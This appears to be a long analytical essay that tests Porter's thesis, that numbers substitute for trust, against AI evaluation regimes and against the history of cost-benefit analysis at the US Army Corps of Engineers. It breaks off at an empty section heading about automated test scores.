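# Quantification as a substitute for trust in AI evaluation

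## What mechanical objectivity means and how the claim can be tested

Companies and governments judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely by numbers, such as test scores, shares of acceptable answers, and limits above which extra rules apply. One reason to use these numbers is that they measure something people need to know. Theodore Porter, a historian at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave another in *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued in 2020), arguing that officials and experts turn to numbers and fixed rules when outsiders do not trust their judgment. If that holds for AI, the main use of a score may be to make a decision acceptable to people who would otherwise dispute it, and a score could do that even if it were a rather poor measure.

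### Evaluations, scores and thresholds

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. For example, a benchmark might consist of 500 software bugs. The AI system produces a repair for each bug, and a checking program runs automated tests on the repaired software. If 310 repairs pass, the score is 62 percent. Nobody has to read the repairs to calculate the score, and two laboratories that follow the same instructions should get roughly the same result. People chose the bugs, wrote the tests and decided how many attempts to allow, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell what those choices were.

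A threshold is a value on a measure at which a duty, restriction or permission takes effect. Legislators and regulators use thresholds to decide whom a rule covers or what a product must achieve. European Union law attaches extra duties to general-purpose models whose training used more than a set amount of computation, and a Chinese standard sets pass rates for chatbot answers. Companies set their own thresholds in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published policy on which capabilities the developer considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do in response.

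An evaluation regime is the set of tests, rules and institutions that people use to judge an AI system and justify a decision about it. The term has to cover more than tests because the same score of 62 percent can serve as an advertisement, a condition of sale or a reason to hold a model back, depending on the rules and institutions.

Applied to such regimes, Porter's argument is that people adopt scored evaluation mainly because others do not trust the evaluators, and less because it measures well. This may be called the substitution claim. Most of the difficulty is in showing that distrust is the main reason, since hardly anyone would deny that it plays some part, or that a score usually measures something.

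### Porter's argument

Many people suppose that numbers spread through business and government because they had worked so well in the study of stars, molecules and cells. Porter doubts it. His cases, among them British actuaries, French state engineers and the US Army Corps of Engineers, support an argument that can be broken into five steps:

1. Some officials and experts make decisions that affect many people although their own authority is weak. Nobody elected them, their profession has modest standing, or powerful rivals can go over their heads.
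2. They face outsiders who have a motive to contest the decisions, and to whom an expert's judgment looks much like bias or favoritism.
3. An impersonal rule, above all a numerical one, protects them from that charge, since whoever applied the rule appears to have had no choice in the matter.
4. They therefore give up part of their discretion (the choices that a rule leaves to the people who write it, apply it or interpret its result), often against their own inclination.
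5. Quantification accordingly spreads where authority is weak and outside pressure strong, and it can do so without anyone imitating a successful science.

Income tax is the simplest illustration of the middle steps. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, points out that a tax authority could ask citizens to contribute their fair share, and they would reply with accounts of their hardships. It could also let experts set each person's bill. Porter grants that these experts might do a better job than the rules, but he finds such a system almost unimaginable because assessments would vary from place to place and people would soon suspect the assessors of abusing their power. A procedure can therefore give worse answers than expert judgment and still be the only one that people will tolerate.

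The history of American accountancy comes closer to a real test, because the experts themselves argued against relying on the numbers and largely lost. In the 1920s and 1930s, prominent accountants argued that published company figures never gave investors enough information and often misled them, that accountancy was an art of interpretation, and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgment. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts without standard categories, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, from dictating everything to it. Porter takes this as a sign of weakness. He defines an elite as those whom others allow to exercise discretion over matters of public interest, and the accountants did not qualify. He uses distrust to explain why the profession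 had to confine itself to numbers, not why accountants use them in the first place, since "where there is money there are bound to be numbers."

Porter also describes this kind of reluctance in *The Greatest Number*, a series of conversations with the software developer Adam Florin that began in 2017. He describes professionals who would have made adjustments and exceptions with a clear conscience if sceptical outsiders had not been watching. He says engineers and accountants often lacked the credibility to deviate from a rule.

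The best evidence for the step about imitation is the order in which fields adopted statistical tests of significance, procedures for deciding whether a result is too large to put down to chance. If fields had adopted the tests to copy the more prestigious hard sciences, physics should have led. Porter finds instead that psychology took them up through parapsychology, whose claims were so suspect that it needed any evidence of objectivity it could find, and through educational psychology, when schools were sorting hundreds of thousands of pupils. Medicine adopted them for testing treatments. American regulators there needed tools that did not depend on discretion, because the field was so contested that outsiders could hardly tell discretion from arbitrariness.

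Meanwhile, statisticians disagreed about the foundations of their field. R. A. Fisher's methods competed with those of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, yet textbooks for psychologists and sociologists blended the two and presented the result simply as statistics. Students learned that departing from the protocol was sloppy or dishonest. Hiding the disagreement makes sense if the aim was a uniform method, but anyone looking for the best method would have had to address it. Porter also gives a more mundane explanation, which is that many of the researchers who sustained the idea of a single statistical method did not know much mathematics. He accepts that social scientists had good scientific reasons for using statistics, since they study populations, but he objects to the insistence on one almost mechanical way of drawing conclusions.

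Porter's view of quantification as a "technology of distance" underlies these cases. Members of a close research group can rely on skills and understandings that they never write down, because they know one another and can see how a colleague works. Strangers cannot do this, so they need knowledge in a public and explicit form, and numbers are easy to pass between them. *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* (1997), a review of the book in *Christianity Today*, quotes its phrase for this, "communication that goes beyond the boundaries of locality and community." The distance need not be geographical. Porter compares weak academic disciplines to "societies of strangers", in which everybody is to some extent an outsider and informal ways of settling disagreements do not work.

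Disciplinary objectivity is Porter's term for the authority that comes from agreement among members of a respected expert community. Mechanical objectivity is the ideal of following a procedure that leaves no room for the personal judgment of whoever applies it. A court relies on disciplinary objectivity when it accepts a diagnosis because several senior physicians agree, and on mechanical objectivity when it finds a driver drunk because a blood alcohol reading exceeds the legal limit. Porter argues that groups fall back on mechanical objectivity when outsiders will not accept their authority as experts.

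People follow rules to varying degrees, and nobody attains the mechanical ideal completely. Accountants, in Porter's words, perform "many surreptitious acts of judgment" while appearing to do routine computation. The influence that economists gain from cost-benefit calculations is "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", because others involve them in important decisions on the understanding that they only calculate.

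The argument also implies that numbers should matter less where authority is secure. Porter cites the French social researcher Frédéric Le Play, who wrote in 1885 that states with a hereditary aristocracy hardly need statistics, since their rulers have grown up to govern and can do so almost by instinct. This implication can be tested. A powerful and trusted institution that still binds itself to scores would count against the thesis, or at least against the claim that distrust is the main motive.

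### Daston and Galison's three ideals

The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison used "mechanical objectivity" in a second sense, for an ideal that scientists held about their own conduct. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) studies scientific atlases, the illustrated reference works from which anatomists, botanists or astronomers learn what the objects of their field look like. Every atlas maker has to decide which specimen to show and how much to tidy it up, and the answers changed over time. *Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 2007) organized this material into a sequence of three ideals.

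The earliest, which they call truth-to-nature, prevailed in the eighteenth century. Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published an atlas of the human skeleton and muscles in 1747. As Daston and Galison describe it, he cleaned, reassembled and propped up a skeleton, checked the position of its bones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it, and had his artist draw it square by square through two grids. He then corrected in the picture whatever was "less perfect" in the specimen. Albinus saw no conflict between exactness and improvement, since he wanted to show the human skeleton and regarded any single one as an approximation to it. His ability to choose a specimen and correct its picture well was what qualified him to make an atlas.

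By the middle of the nineteenth century, many scientists regarded that sort of correction as a temptation. They wanted a camera, a tracing or a fixed procedure to produce images with as little interference as possible. Erwin Christeller's atlas of healthy and diseased organs (1927) is a late and rather extreme example. He had his tissue sections photographed and reproduced with their torn edges showing. He removed dust and cracks but corrected nothing else, and he thought it his duty to show the limits of the technique. He admitted that drawings often had virtues that photographs lacked and that his color process was crude, but he still preferred the photographs as evidence because no one's judgment had entered into them. Daston and Galison describe this as sacrificing accuracy for objectivity.

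In the twentieth century, a third ideal, trained judgment, partly reversed mechanical objectivity by accepting experienced experts' interpretation as a legitimate part of producing knowledge. A 1941 atlas of electroencephalography, the recording of the brain's electrical activity, set out to train readers to reach diagnoses "from subjective criteria". Its preface, which Daston and Galison quote, recommended measurements wherever possible but held that the most valuable instrument was a "seeing eye" formed by complete familiarity with the material. Trained judgment also differed from the truth-to-nature of Albinus. Galison (2014) explains in *Scientific Forms of Sight* that truth-to-nature called for a sage or genius and mechanical objectivity for a self-restrained worker, while trained judgment calls for an expert, whose skill others can acquire through apprenticeship. The older ideals persisted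 alongside the new one, and a review of the 2007 book in *American Scientist* (2008) notes that field guides still show a composite bird rather than a particular bird.

Galison's *Algorists Dream of Objectivity* attributes the return of judgment chiefly to performance. Early attempts to read brain recordings by frequency analysis could not match expert readers, and trained observers sorted stellar spectra more accurately and consistently than any rule-bound procedure. In these sciences, a mechanical method lost ground once its users saw that it did worse, as one would expect when people want accuracy and nobody outside is threatening them.

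Porter's officials restrain themselves because others suspect them, whereas Daston and Galison's scientists suspected themselves. They feared that their own theories, hopes and tastes would influence their images, and they treated self-restraint as a moral duty. Daston and Galison illustrate the difference with an episode from the early years of X-rays, when American surgeons worried that patients would use X-ray photographs against them in malpractice suits. Juries tended to believe a photograph, although a careless or dishonest operator could exaggerate a deformity by placing the plate badly. The American Surgical Association unanimously advised its members to learn to read the images themselves. The surgeons feared deception by others, whereas researchers feared "the more insidious threat from within."

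The episode fits poorly with a simple version of Porter's thesis, because the professionals under hostile scrutiny asserted their expertise while the outsiders trusted the mechanical record. Surgeons, unlike accountants, presumably had the standing to respond this way. If so, the case fits Porter's emphasis on weak authority, but it also shows that outside pressure alone is not enough to make experts defend themselves by appealing to a procedure.

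The two accounts have some overlap. Porter traces modern statistics in part to the personal ethic of Karl Pearson, the British mathematician who demanded "self-elimination" from the scientist. Pearson at first left this to the individual conscience and later looked for a method that would secure it. His philosophy was best received by American social scientists, who could use its ideal of self-discipline to gain credibility in a political culture that trusted experts less than Europe's did. However, only Porter's account directly supports a link between weak authority and the appeal of numbers. Daston and Galison mostly studied pictures, and their scientists had no hostile legislature to satisfy. Their work does establish that people may knowingly accept a less accurate result to keep judgment out of it. *From daguerreotypes to algorithms* (2016) applies their three ideals to disputes about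 algorithms and the accountability of experts. This helps describe what an algorithm displaces, but it doesn't explain why anyone wanted the displacement.

### Thick rules, thin rules and the word "objective"

Mechanical objectivity depends on rules, and Daston's later book *Rules* (2022) distinguishes thick rules from thin ones. A thick rule comes with examples, warnings and exceptions, and the person applying it has to use discretion. An example from marking examinations is "Reward original arguments, but not at the expense of the evidence." A thin rule, such as "One mark for each answer that matches the key," is short and explicit, and anyone can follow it, even without understanding its purpose. Thin rules work well when the cases are much alike, and somebody usually has to make them alike first, in this instance by setting questions that have a single right answer.

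A benchmark's scoring rule is typically thin. Safety policies are harder to classify. A company may promise to add safeguards once a model gives "significant" help to someone building a weapon. This looks like a threshold, but an expert must still decide what counts as significant, so the rule is thick even if a numerical test provides some of the evidence.

Douglas (2004), in *The irreducible complexity of objectivity*, writes that the many uses of the word "objective" share a rhetorical force: "I endorse this and you should too." The philosopher Arthur Fine had argued in 1998 that calling an inquiry objective means that its procedures make its results worthy of trust, which is a weaker claim than saying that the results correspond to reality. On this view, a regulator who calls a benchmark objective is partly asking people to rely on it, and the description is not evidence that they should.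 Douglas thinks the word does more than persuade, and she asks what else it conveys. Still, the philosophers Reiss and Sprenger observe that people treat objectivity both as a good reason for valuing scientific knowledge and as the basis of science's authority in society. A procedure that secures this authority is not guaranteed to produce knowledge.

### Legitimacy and accuracy

Accuracy is how closely a score tracks the property that people use it to judge. It requires reliability, meaning that repeating the measurement gives much the same result, and validity, meaning that the measurement captures the right property. When the property is abstract, such as "programming ability" or "safety", the relevant kind of validity is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. In the example of the 500 software faults, the system might score 62 percent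 on every run. The score would then be highly reliable, but more runs could not show whether passing the automated tests amounts to good programming.

A figure can change even when the thing it is supposed to track does not. Porter's *Our touching faith in numbers* gives the example of Covid-19, where an administration could lower the measured incidence of the disease by testing fewer people. The count was real, but it was no longer a good measure of how many people were ill.

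Legitimacy, by contrast, means that the people who must live with a decision accept it as rightly made. In this sense it is a fact about people, and an observer can establish it by checking whether they comply, complain, sue or look for a way around the decision. Whether they ought to accept the decision is a separate question. People may accept a score only because they do not know how its makers arrived at it, and they may reject a sound expert judgment out of unfounded suspicion.

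An inaccurate rule can also deserve acceptance. In Porter and Florin's conversations, Porter warns against idealizing a welfare system in which a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. The officials may favor people who resemble them or live nearby, and applicants they see as different will suffer even if nobody intends harm. A rule that ignores individual circumstances gets many cases slightly wrong, yet it "enforces a kind of equality." Someone could accept the rule for that reason while knowing that it is inaccurate. So the substitution claim, if true, would not by itself discredit an evaluation regime. It would mean that critics and defenders of the regime should argue about fairness and consent as well as measurement.

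### Rival explanations

The first rival explanation for preferring scores is that they are more accurate. Galison describes a 1996 review by two psychologists at the University of Minnesota, William Grove and Paul Meehl, who compared formal methods of prediction, such as actuarial tables and regression equations, with the informal judgment of experts. The review covered 136 studies, on subjects from sentencing to psychiatry, and the formal method was at least as accurate in 128 of them, a count that includes ties. An evaluator who knows this literature has a reason to prefer scores even when everybody trusts her. A more important limitation than the ties is that later events can check predictions about reoffending, success at college or the course of an illness, but may never check a claim that an AI model is safe enough to release, or may do so only through a disaster. In that case, the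 record of formal methods in other fields is a weaker guide.

A second possibility is coordination. People often need a common measure more than a perfect one. In the late nineteenth century, leading scientists argued fiercely over the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. Porter and Florin discuss the episode, and Porter thinks most scientific organizations just wanted to make their results communicable to all scientists, and assumed that somebody's standard would prevail or that a compromise would be found. The British version largely won, which benefited British manufacturers. Such motives have little to do with distrust of the person taking the measurement.

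Cost is another explanation for the reliance on numbers, and perhaps an underrated one. Running automated tests on 500 software repairs takes little time and money, whereas skilled engineers must be paid to read them. Numbers also provide legal certainty. A company needs to know before it acts whether a duty will apply to it, and it can tell this more clearly from a numerical threshold than from a word like "dangerous". Even officials whom everyone trusted would have reason to give the companies they regulate a clear threshold.

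Any of these purposes can operate alongside distrust, and several usually do. The accountants' standards protected regulators from suspicion, but they also allowed investors to compare firms. A number's origins therefore seldom reveal which purpose dominated.

### Four questions for an evaluation regime

The substitution claim does, however, have consequences that its rivals lack, and four questions bring them out:

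1. Who had to be convinced, and why did they not trust the judges?
2. What judgment did the number replace?
3. Where did discretion go?
4. Did people change their use of the number once they knew its errors?

If distrust explains a score, there must be identifiable people, such as investors, legislators, courts or a rival agency, who had some reason to doubt the evaluators and whose refusal to accept their judgment would have mattered. These people must also have been able to see the number, or at least to know that it existed. The substitution claim fits poorly when a regulator keeps its results secret and can impose its decisions without persuading anybody, though it may fit better if the regulator's officials had to defend themselves to a minister or to their own lawyers.

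Asking what judgment a number replaced helps avoid claiming substitution where there was nothing to replace. The American accountants had an established practice of interpretation, which standard categories displaced. When a new kind of AI system appears, there may be no recognized experts to assess it, in which case the first benchmark does not replace expert judgment. The benchmark may still gain authority later at the expense of experts who have since learned to assess such systems more accurately than the benchmark can.

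Using a number rarely removes discretion, so it helps to find out who holds that discretion afterward. Feinberg, in *The Myth of Objective Data*, imagines a research team that counts smartphone users' steps to measure how much the residents of an area move. The team asks participants to describe their gait as smooth, bouncy or semi-bouncy, and builds a correction that accounts for 80 percent of the variation between phones, though it has tested only three models. The researchers eventually forget that the correction was partial. They never provided for people who walk with a prosthesis, or thought much about whether steps are a good proxy for movement. Each choice was reasonable, but none is visible in the final count. AI evaluators make similar choices about which tasks to include, how many attempts to allow and how to treat doubtful answers, and someone must also decide what a score permits.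 If the people making these choices are the ones outsiders already distrusted, the number has changed the appearance of their power more than its extent.

The question about known errors separates the explanations most sharply. As long as everyone believes a number is accurate, people who want accuracy and people who want acceptance will both use it, so their conduct looks the same. Once the number turns out to be wrong, someone who wanted accuracy should correct it, restrict its use or give it up, even at some sacrifice, while someone who wanted acceptance has no such reason to act as long as the audience remains content. Christeller's case complicates this a little. He kept an image he knew to be inferior, though he had no outsider to placate, but he at least printed the defects for all to see.

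Continued use of a faulty number does not prove the claim, because rival explanations also predict it. A cheap test with known faults may be better than a careful one that nobody can afford to run. Developers may keep a flawed benchmark because all the earlier results use it and could not be compared with results from a new one. A legislature may keep a crude threshold because firms can tell in advance which side of it they are on. To support the claim of substitution, one would have to show that a more accurate alternative was available at tolerable cost, that it would have served coordination and legal certainty about as well, and that people passed it over because it relied too visibly on someone's judgment.

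Abandoning a number does not refute the claim either. An institution that cared only about acceptance would also drop a number if publicity about an error made people stop accepting it. The best evidence therefore comes from periods when the people running a test knew its faults and the people they had to convince did not. The kind of repair matters as well. Porter's tax authorities respond to each loophole with more regulations, which define deductions more explicitly but do not necessarily make anyone's tax bill fairer. Evaluators under criticism can likewise standardize the number of attempts, publish the scoring code and forbid exceptions until nobody could accuse them of favoritism, and the test may still measure the wrong thing.

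## Cost-benefit analysis at the US Army Corps of Engineers

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds harbors, canals, levees and dams. Early in the twentieth century, outsiders seldom questioned its engineers' figures on which projects were worth the money. By the 1950s the engineers had to follow detailed rules for adding up benefits and costs, and the Corps was hiring economists to help. Porter treats this change as his central evidence that distrust produces quantification. The case is a fairly good test because the agency and its work stayed much the same while the pressure on it grew.

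### From accepted figures to a legal requirement

Governments had long defended public works by arguing that the benefits would exceed the costs. Porter traces the argument back at least to the seventeenth century but finds that it did not become routine until the twentieth. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, his chapter on the Corps in *Trust in Numbers*, people usually accepted the agency's early figures on its authority alone, so it had little need to standardize its methods. The congressional committees that oversaw the Corps did not inquire very closely either, since their members wanted projects for their districts.

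The Corps standardized some of its cost-benefit analysis before it faced any serious attack. The National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) dates this standardization to the 1920s, when new flood-control laws were enlarging the Corps's budget and Congress had ordered a study of every major river basin in the country.

The legal requirement followed in the Flood Control Act of 1936, in which Congress declared that the federal government should take part in flood-control works if the "benefits to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the estimated costs. After that, the Corps had to find a benefit-cost ratio above one before a flood-control project could go ahead. Within a few years Congress wrote similar requirements for navigation and irrigation.

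Congress was mainly protecting itself from its own members, who tended to vote for one another's dams. The National Research Council quotes Porter's description of the act as a heroic effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits." *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Lohmann, 1997), which relies on Porter's history but disagrees with some of his conclusions, explains that when a member tried to attach a dubious project to a bill, the others could reply that the Corps had to analyze it first. In a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history, a veteran of the agency remarks that a congressman worries less about the benefit-cost ratio of a project in his own district than does a colleague elsewhere who does not want to pay for it.

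The act did not specify how to measure a benefit. Two years earlier, a committee under the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, had proposed using a general formula to count recreation, scenery and other "intangible factors". The act's wording, "to whomsoever they may accrue", was broad enough to include them.

### How opponents shaped the rules

New Deal spending on dams and waterways brought stronger opposition. Electric utilities, which regarded power stations at public dams as creeping socialism, argued at congressional hearings that the Corps had overvalued its electricity by ignoring how demand varies during the day. Railroads made a similar case against canals. Under their questioning, the Corps had to explain its sampling methods, its traffic forecasts, the savings it expected over other kinds of transport and the interest rates it assumed. These opponents rarely won, but they made it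 hard for the agency to defend its discretion. Porter finds that the Corps spelled out its methods in detail mainly in reply to such challenges.

Conflict with other federal agencies caused even more trouble. The Corps was responsible for navigation and flood control, the Bureau of Reclamation for irrigation dams in the dry western states, and the Department of Agriculture for preventing soil erosion, but a single dam could affect all of these. On the Kings River in California, both the Corps and the Bureau wanted to build a large dam. A presidential directive made the choice depend on whether irrigation or flood control would provide more of the benefits. The two agencies measured the benefits by different methods and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. *In Numbers We Trust* (1997),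 Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that small and large farmers had competing interests in the outcome and manipulated the analyses.

In 1946 the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee, made up of the rival agencies, appointed a group to work out procedures they could all accept. The group published *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950), which officials called the Green Book. Agencies could ignore its guidelines until the end of 1952, when the Bureau of the Budget's Circular A-47 made them mandatory within the executive branch. By Porter's account, the agencies turned to economic theory because they had failed to negotiate uniform methods. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust*, stresses that engineers practiced cost-benefit analysis before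 economists did.

Lohmann mentions a proposal for an interagency Board of Impartial Analysis, which would have given oversight to a group of people instead of a list of rules. The Corps and Congress rejected it in 1949. This comes close to the evidence that the substitution claim needs, since they passed over an alternative that relied on judgment. However, they may simply have not wanted a powerful overseer.

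### One dam, four ratios

An invented example shows why the agencies fought over methods. Suppose a dam costs $100 million to build and prevents $4.5 million of flood damage a year for 50 years, and ignore the cost of upkeep. The benefits add up to $225 million, but most of them arrive decades later, and economists count a future dollar as worth less than a present one. The discount rate determines how much less. If the rate is r, a benefit of B dollars a year for n years has a present value of

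B × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r

Raising the discount rate from 2.5 to 4.5 percent lowers the present value of the flood benefits from $127.6 million to $88.9 million, and the benefit-cost ratio from 1.28 to 0.89. Most of the difference comes from the later decades. The $4.5 million saved in year 50 has a present value of about $1.3 million at the lower rate and $0.5 million at the higher one.

Both rates are realistic. Before the government prescribed a common formula, the Corps generally used 4 to 5 percent, the Bureau of Reclamation 2.5 percent and the Department of Agriculture 2 percent. The Bureau could therefore have justified this dam when the Corps could not, even if their engineers agreed about the river.

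Suppose the lake behind the dam attracts 150,000 visitors a year. The National Research Council reports that Corps guidance in 2002 valued a day of general recreation at between $2.90 and $8.69, and that analysts chose a figure within that range by scoring the quality of the experience on a points system. At the bottom of the range, the dam's benefits still fall short of its costs, but at the top they comfortably exceed them.

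| Benefits counted | Discount rate | Present value of benefits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood control | 2.5% | $127.6 million | 1.28 |
| Flood control | 4.5% | $88.9 million | 0.89 |
| Flood control, and recreation at $2.90 a visit | 4.5% | $97.5 million | 0.98 |
| Flood control, and recreation at $8.69 a visit | 4.5% | $114.7 million | 1.15 |

The same effect appears in real projects. In *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects*, the Congressional Research Service (2016) recalculated the benefit-cost ratio for a floodwall and levee in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. The ratio was 1.2 at a discount rate of 4.125 percent and 0.69 at 7 percent. A beach project in New Jersey was less sensitive, falling from 2.3 at 3.5 percent to 1.9 at 7 percent, because the Corps would have to keep replacing the sand, which would spread the costs over time as well as the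 benefits. The choice of rate can therefore affect whether engineers recommend a wall or a beach, and whether they recommend building anything.

### How far the ratios constrained decisions

At first the Corps could openly override a low benefit-cost ratio. Lohmann, citing Porter, reports that in the 1940s it declared projects in Michigan, Alaska and Pennsylvania justified for reasons such as the "welfare of the communities", although their ratios ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. In 1945 Congress pressed the Corps to justify a Maryland dam it had rejected. Within a few days the Corps raised the ratio from 0.37 to 1.5 by adding benefits for water supply, pollution control and power generation downstream. Other groups also counted indirect benefits. The Bureau of Reclamation credited one dam with the value of the bread that bakers might make from wheat grown on the irrigated land. A group of local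 enthusiasts estimated how many grasshoppers the seagulls on a proposed reservoir would eat, and added the value of the grain saved.

Even so, the requirement seems to have prevented some bad projects. *Introduction to Benefit–Cost Volume* (2007), which introduces the collection containing Porter's later essay, reports that Porter found the Corps highly successful in reducing wasteful spending. This finding is compatible with the Maryland episode if Congress seldom pushed so hard and most sponsors of hopeless projects gave up or never applied. The ratio also gave the Corps an excuse to reject projects it did not want to build, so it sometimes protected the agency's discretion rather than limiting it.

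Control over the assumptions later became a political issue. In October 1973 a federal council adopted a formula that put the discount rate at 6.875 percent. Less than six months later Congress restored the previous formula by law, which lowered the rate to 5.625 percent and made most projects look better. By 2016 the executive branch was using a separate rate of 7 percent to decide which projects to include in its budget request, and it largely excluded those with a benefit-cost ratio below 2.5. The same project could therefore pass one test and fail the other. *Breaking The Golden Rule*, a history of a lawsuit over a Louisiana canal, reports that President Jimmy Carter had earlier proposed stopping as many as eighty Corps projects on benefit-cost grounds. Facing South's *Over A Barrel* reports that Congress often exempted bad projects from its own minimum guidelines.

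The accuracy of the forecasts is harder to judge, since nobody can fully check a 50-year estimate until the 50 years have passed. More is known about faults in the methods. The magazine Resources reported that the Corps had known for some years about deficiencies in how it estimated the benefits of waterways, and that in 1960 it began an overhaul to correct some built-in biases. The overhaul is consistent with a concern for accuracy, although the Corps was slow to act.

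Another known fault has worked against the Corps. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency estimates future benefits without inflation, but the law requires it to discount them at an interest rate that includes inflation. This makes long-lived projects look worse than they should. The Corps would hardly have chosen this combination if it wanted only to get its projects approved. The better explanation is that Congress fixed the formula and everyone has to use it.

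The veteran in the Corps's oral history doubted that years of refinement had improved the results much: "The sophistication makes it appear like we are getting better answers." Lohmann quotes the economists Steve Hanke and Richard Walker, who examined a Bureau of Reclamation project in 1974 and similarly concluded that nobody had made cost-benefit analysis "impartial or indisputable".

A later dispute over locks on the upper Mississippi suggests that the Corps could still decide on a project first and then look for a justification. Barge companies and their allies in Congress wanted bigger locks. According to the magazine Grist, Corps generals disbanded the team studying the project and told a new one to find a justification. A Corps economist wrote that if the traffic projections and other variables failed to show a need, "then we have to figure out some other way to do it." The Corps called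 the general charge that nobody could trust it to do an objective study "simply not true".

### French engineers and British actuaries

Porter compares the Corps with the state engineers of nineteenth-century France to show that experts can calculate a great deal without giving up their judgment. The French engineers, whose training centered on mathematics, planned roads, bridges, canals and railways. In 1844 one of them, Jules Dupuit, published a method for deciding whether a bridge was worth building, almost a century before Congress required anything similar. The review in Christianity Today describes the engineers' debates over how to estimate the freight and passengers a road would carry.

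The French state engineers formed a recognized elite. *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power* traces their common identity to the École Polytechnique, the engineering school that France founded in 1794. Elected politicians and other agencies found it harder to challenge these engineers than to challenge the Army Corps, so the engineers could treat a calculation as one consideration among several.

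The British actuaries are a closer comparison in one respect, because politicians did consider imposing rules on them. Some insurance companies had collected premiums and then failed, leaving customers with nothing. A parliamentary committee asked how the government could tell whether a company was sound. Experienced actuaries from reputable firms answered that no fixed procedure could determine this. According to Porter's account, quoted on the blog Surfing Complexity, they said that a sound company depended on "judgment and discretion" and that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors". Charles Ansell, who had testified to another committee a decade earlier, feared that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant mathematician fresh from university with no practical experience.

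The actuaries deflected the proposed standards. According to Ravetz, they also argued that too much openness would alarm the public unnecessarily, and proposed private understandings with the government instead. Their warning about uniform errors was reasonable, since a bad formula would produce errors in the same direction for every company. It also suited firms that did not want outsiders inspecting their books. Ravetz thinks this closed, informal style of regulation persisted in Britain, and partly blames it for the "mad cow" epidemic, when a complacent government failed to create a database of affected herds.

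### Objections to Porter's explanation

Distrust of the Corps explains the detailed rules better than it explains the original requirement. The agency began to standardize in the 1920s, and Congress required the ratio in 1936, but Porter dates the bitter controversy over its figures to about 1940. Growing budgets may account for much of the earlier change. A government that has to choose among hundreds of projects needs a common way to compare them, even if it trusts its engineers.

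Lohmann also identifies a financial motive. Local authorities had to repay many of a project's costs, but national taxpayers covered the share that officials assigned to intangible benefits such as recreation. Sponsors therefore had good reason to put a monetary value on these benefits, whether or not anyone suspected the Corps of bias.

Porter's idea of weakness also needs qualifying. The Corps belonged to the Army, usually defeated the railroads and had the support of Congress against a popular president. If the only sign of its weakness is that it adopted rules, the argument is circular. The Corps is better described as exposed to challenge, because despite its prestige, its rivals had their own experts and political patrons and could keep contesting its figures. French engineers seldom faced such opponents.

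People also adopt some numbers because they work. Ravetz, who admired Porter's book, compares our faith in numbers with an earlier faith in astrology but grants that the modern kind is "better founded". *Cost-benefit analysis can increase trust in decision makers* draws on Stephen Breyer's argument that institutions earn trust partly by "doing a difficult job well". If Breyer is right, accuracy is one way to gain acceptance, and a measure that keeps failing should eventually lose acceptance.

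Strong states count things too, and distrust of officials doesn't explain much of this counting. According to the Christianity Today review, people in regions of eighteenth-century Europe treated their own bushel measures as a symbol of liberty, and it took state power to replace them. In the twentieth century, a confident French state paid economists to build national accounts and models of the economy. Porter can fairly reply, as he does about accountants, that he uses distrust to explain why experts bind themselves to numbers, not why anyone counts, but that reply narrows his thesis.

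The new rules also failed to end the arguments. Lohmann observes that the more explicitly officials set out the basis of the calculation, the more people disputed it. His example is a British commission that had to choose a site for a new London airport after local opposition had defeated the government's first choice. The commission carried out the most thorough cost-benefit analysis that Britain had seen, and the parties accepted its premises at the start. Critics later ridiculed the analysis for pricing a Norman church at its fire insurance value of £50,000, and in 1971 the government disregarded the commission's recommendation. The Cato Institute describes a similar result in the Chehalis Basin of Washington State, where cost-benefit analysis added to a long political dispute over flood control. These cases suggest that a calculation protects officials best when few outsiders examine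 it. They don't show that officials had some motive other than gaining acceptance, since people can seek acceptance and fail to get it.

Despite these problems, Porter does not recommend returning to the old system. He writes that the agencies increasingly had to choose between "naked politics and quantitative objectivity", and he concedes that rules can restrain favoritism. The Corps's ratio could do so even though people manipulated it, because a legislator who wanted a bad dam needed somebody to put the inflated benefits in writing, where a railroad or a rival agency could attack them.

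Many economists would prefer a less rigid rule. The National Research Council criticized requiring the Corps to treat the ratio as a strict test, because a single number can obscure uncertainty and leave out who gains, who loses and what cannot be measured in money. It wanted officials to use the analysis to inform their decisions. That is sensible advice for an agency whose judgment people trust, but Congress had imposed the test because it did not trust its own members to choose projects on their merits.

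### What to expect of later evaluation regimes

If Porter's explanation holds beyond the Corps, we should expect evaluators to write more detailed rules about whatever a powerful outsider attacked, soon after the outsider challenges their results. We should also expect evaluators whom nobody can easily challenge to calculate when it is useful but keep the final judgment for themselves. Some may defend that judgment by appealing to experience, as the actuaries did. The AI evaluation group METR, for example, relies heavily on expert judgment when it reviews a developer's report on risk.

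Discretion will probably move into assumptions that few outsiders read, as it did at the Corps with the discount rate and the value of a day's recreation. A suspicious number of results will probably also fall just above the passing threshold, because people whose project scores 0.95 will look for a benefit they forgot, but they have no reason to look for a forgotten cost if it scores 1.05.

The explanation would be less plausible if evaluators wrote detailed rules without having been challenged, or corrected a flattering measure before outsiders noticed the fault. The Corps overhauled its waterway estimates in 1960, but this is not a clear example of such a correction, because the railroads had been attacking those estimates for about twenty years.

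## Automated test scores compared with the judgment of software maintainers

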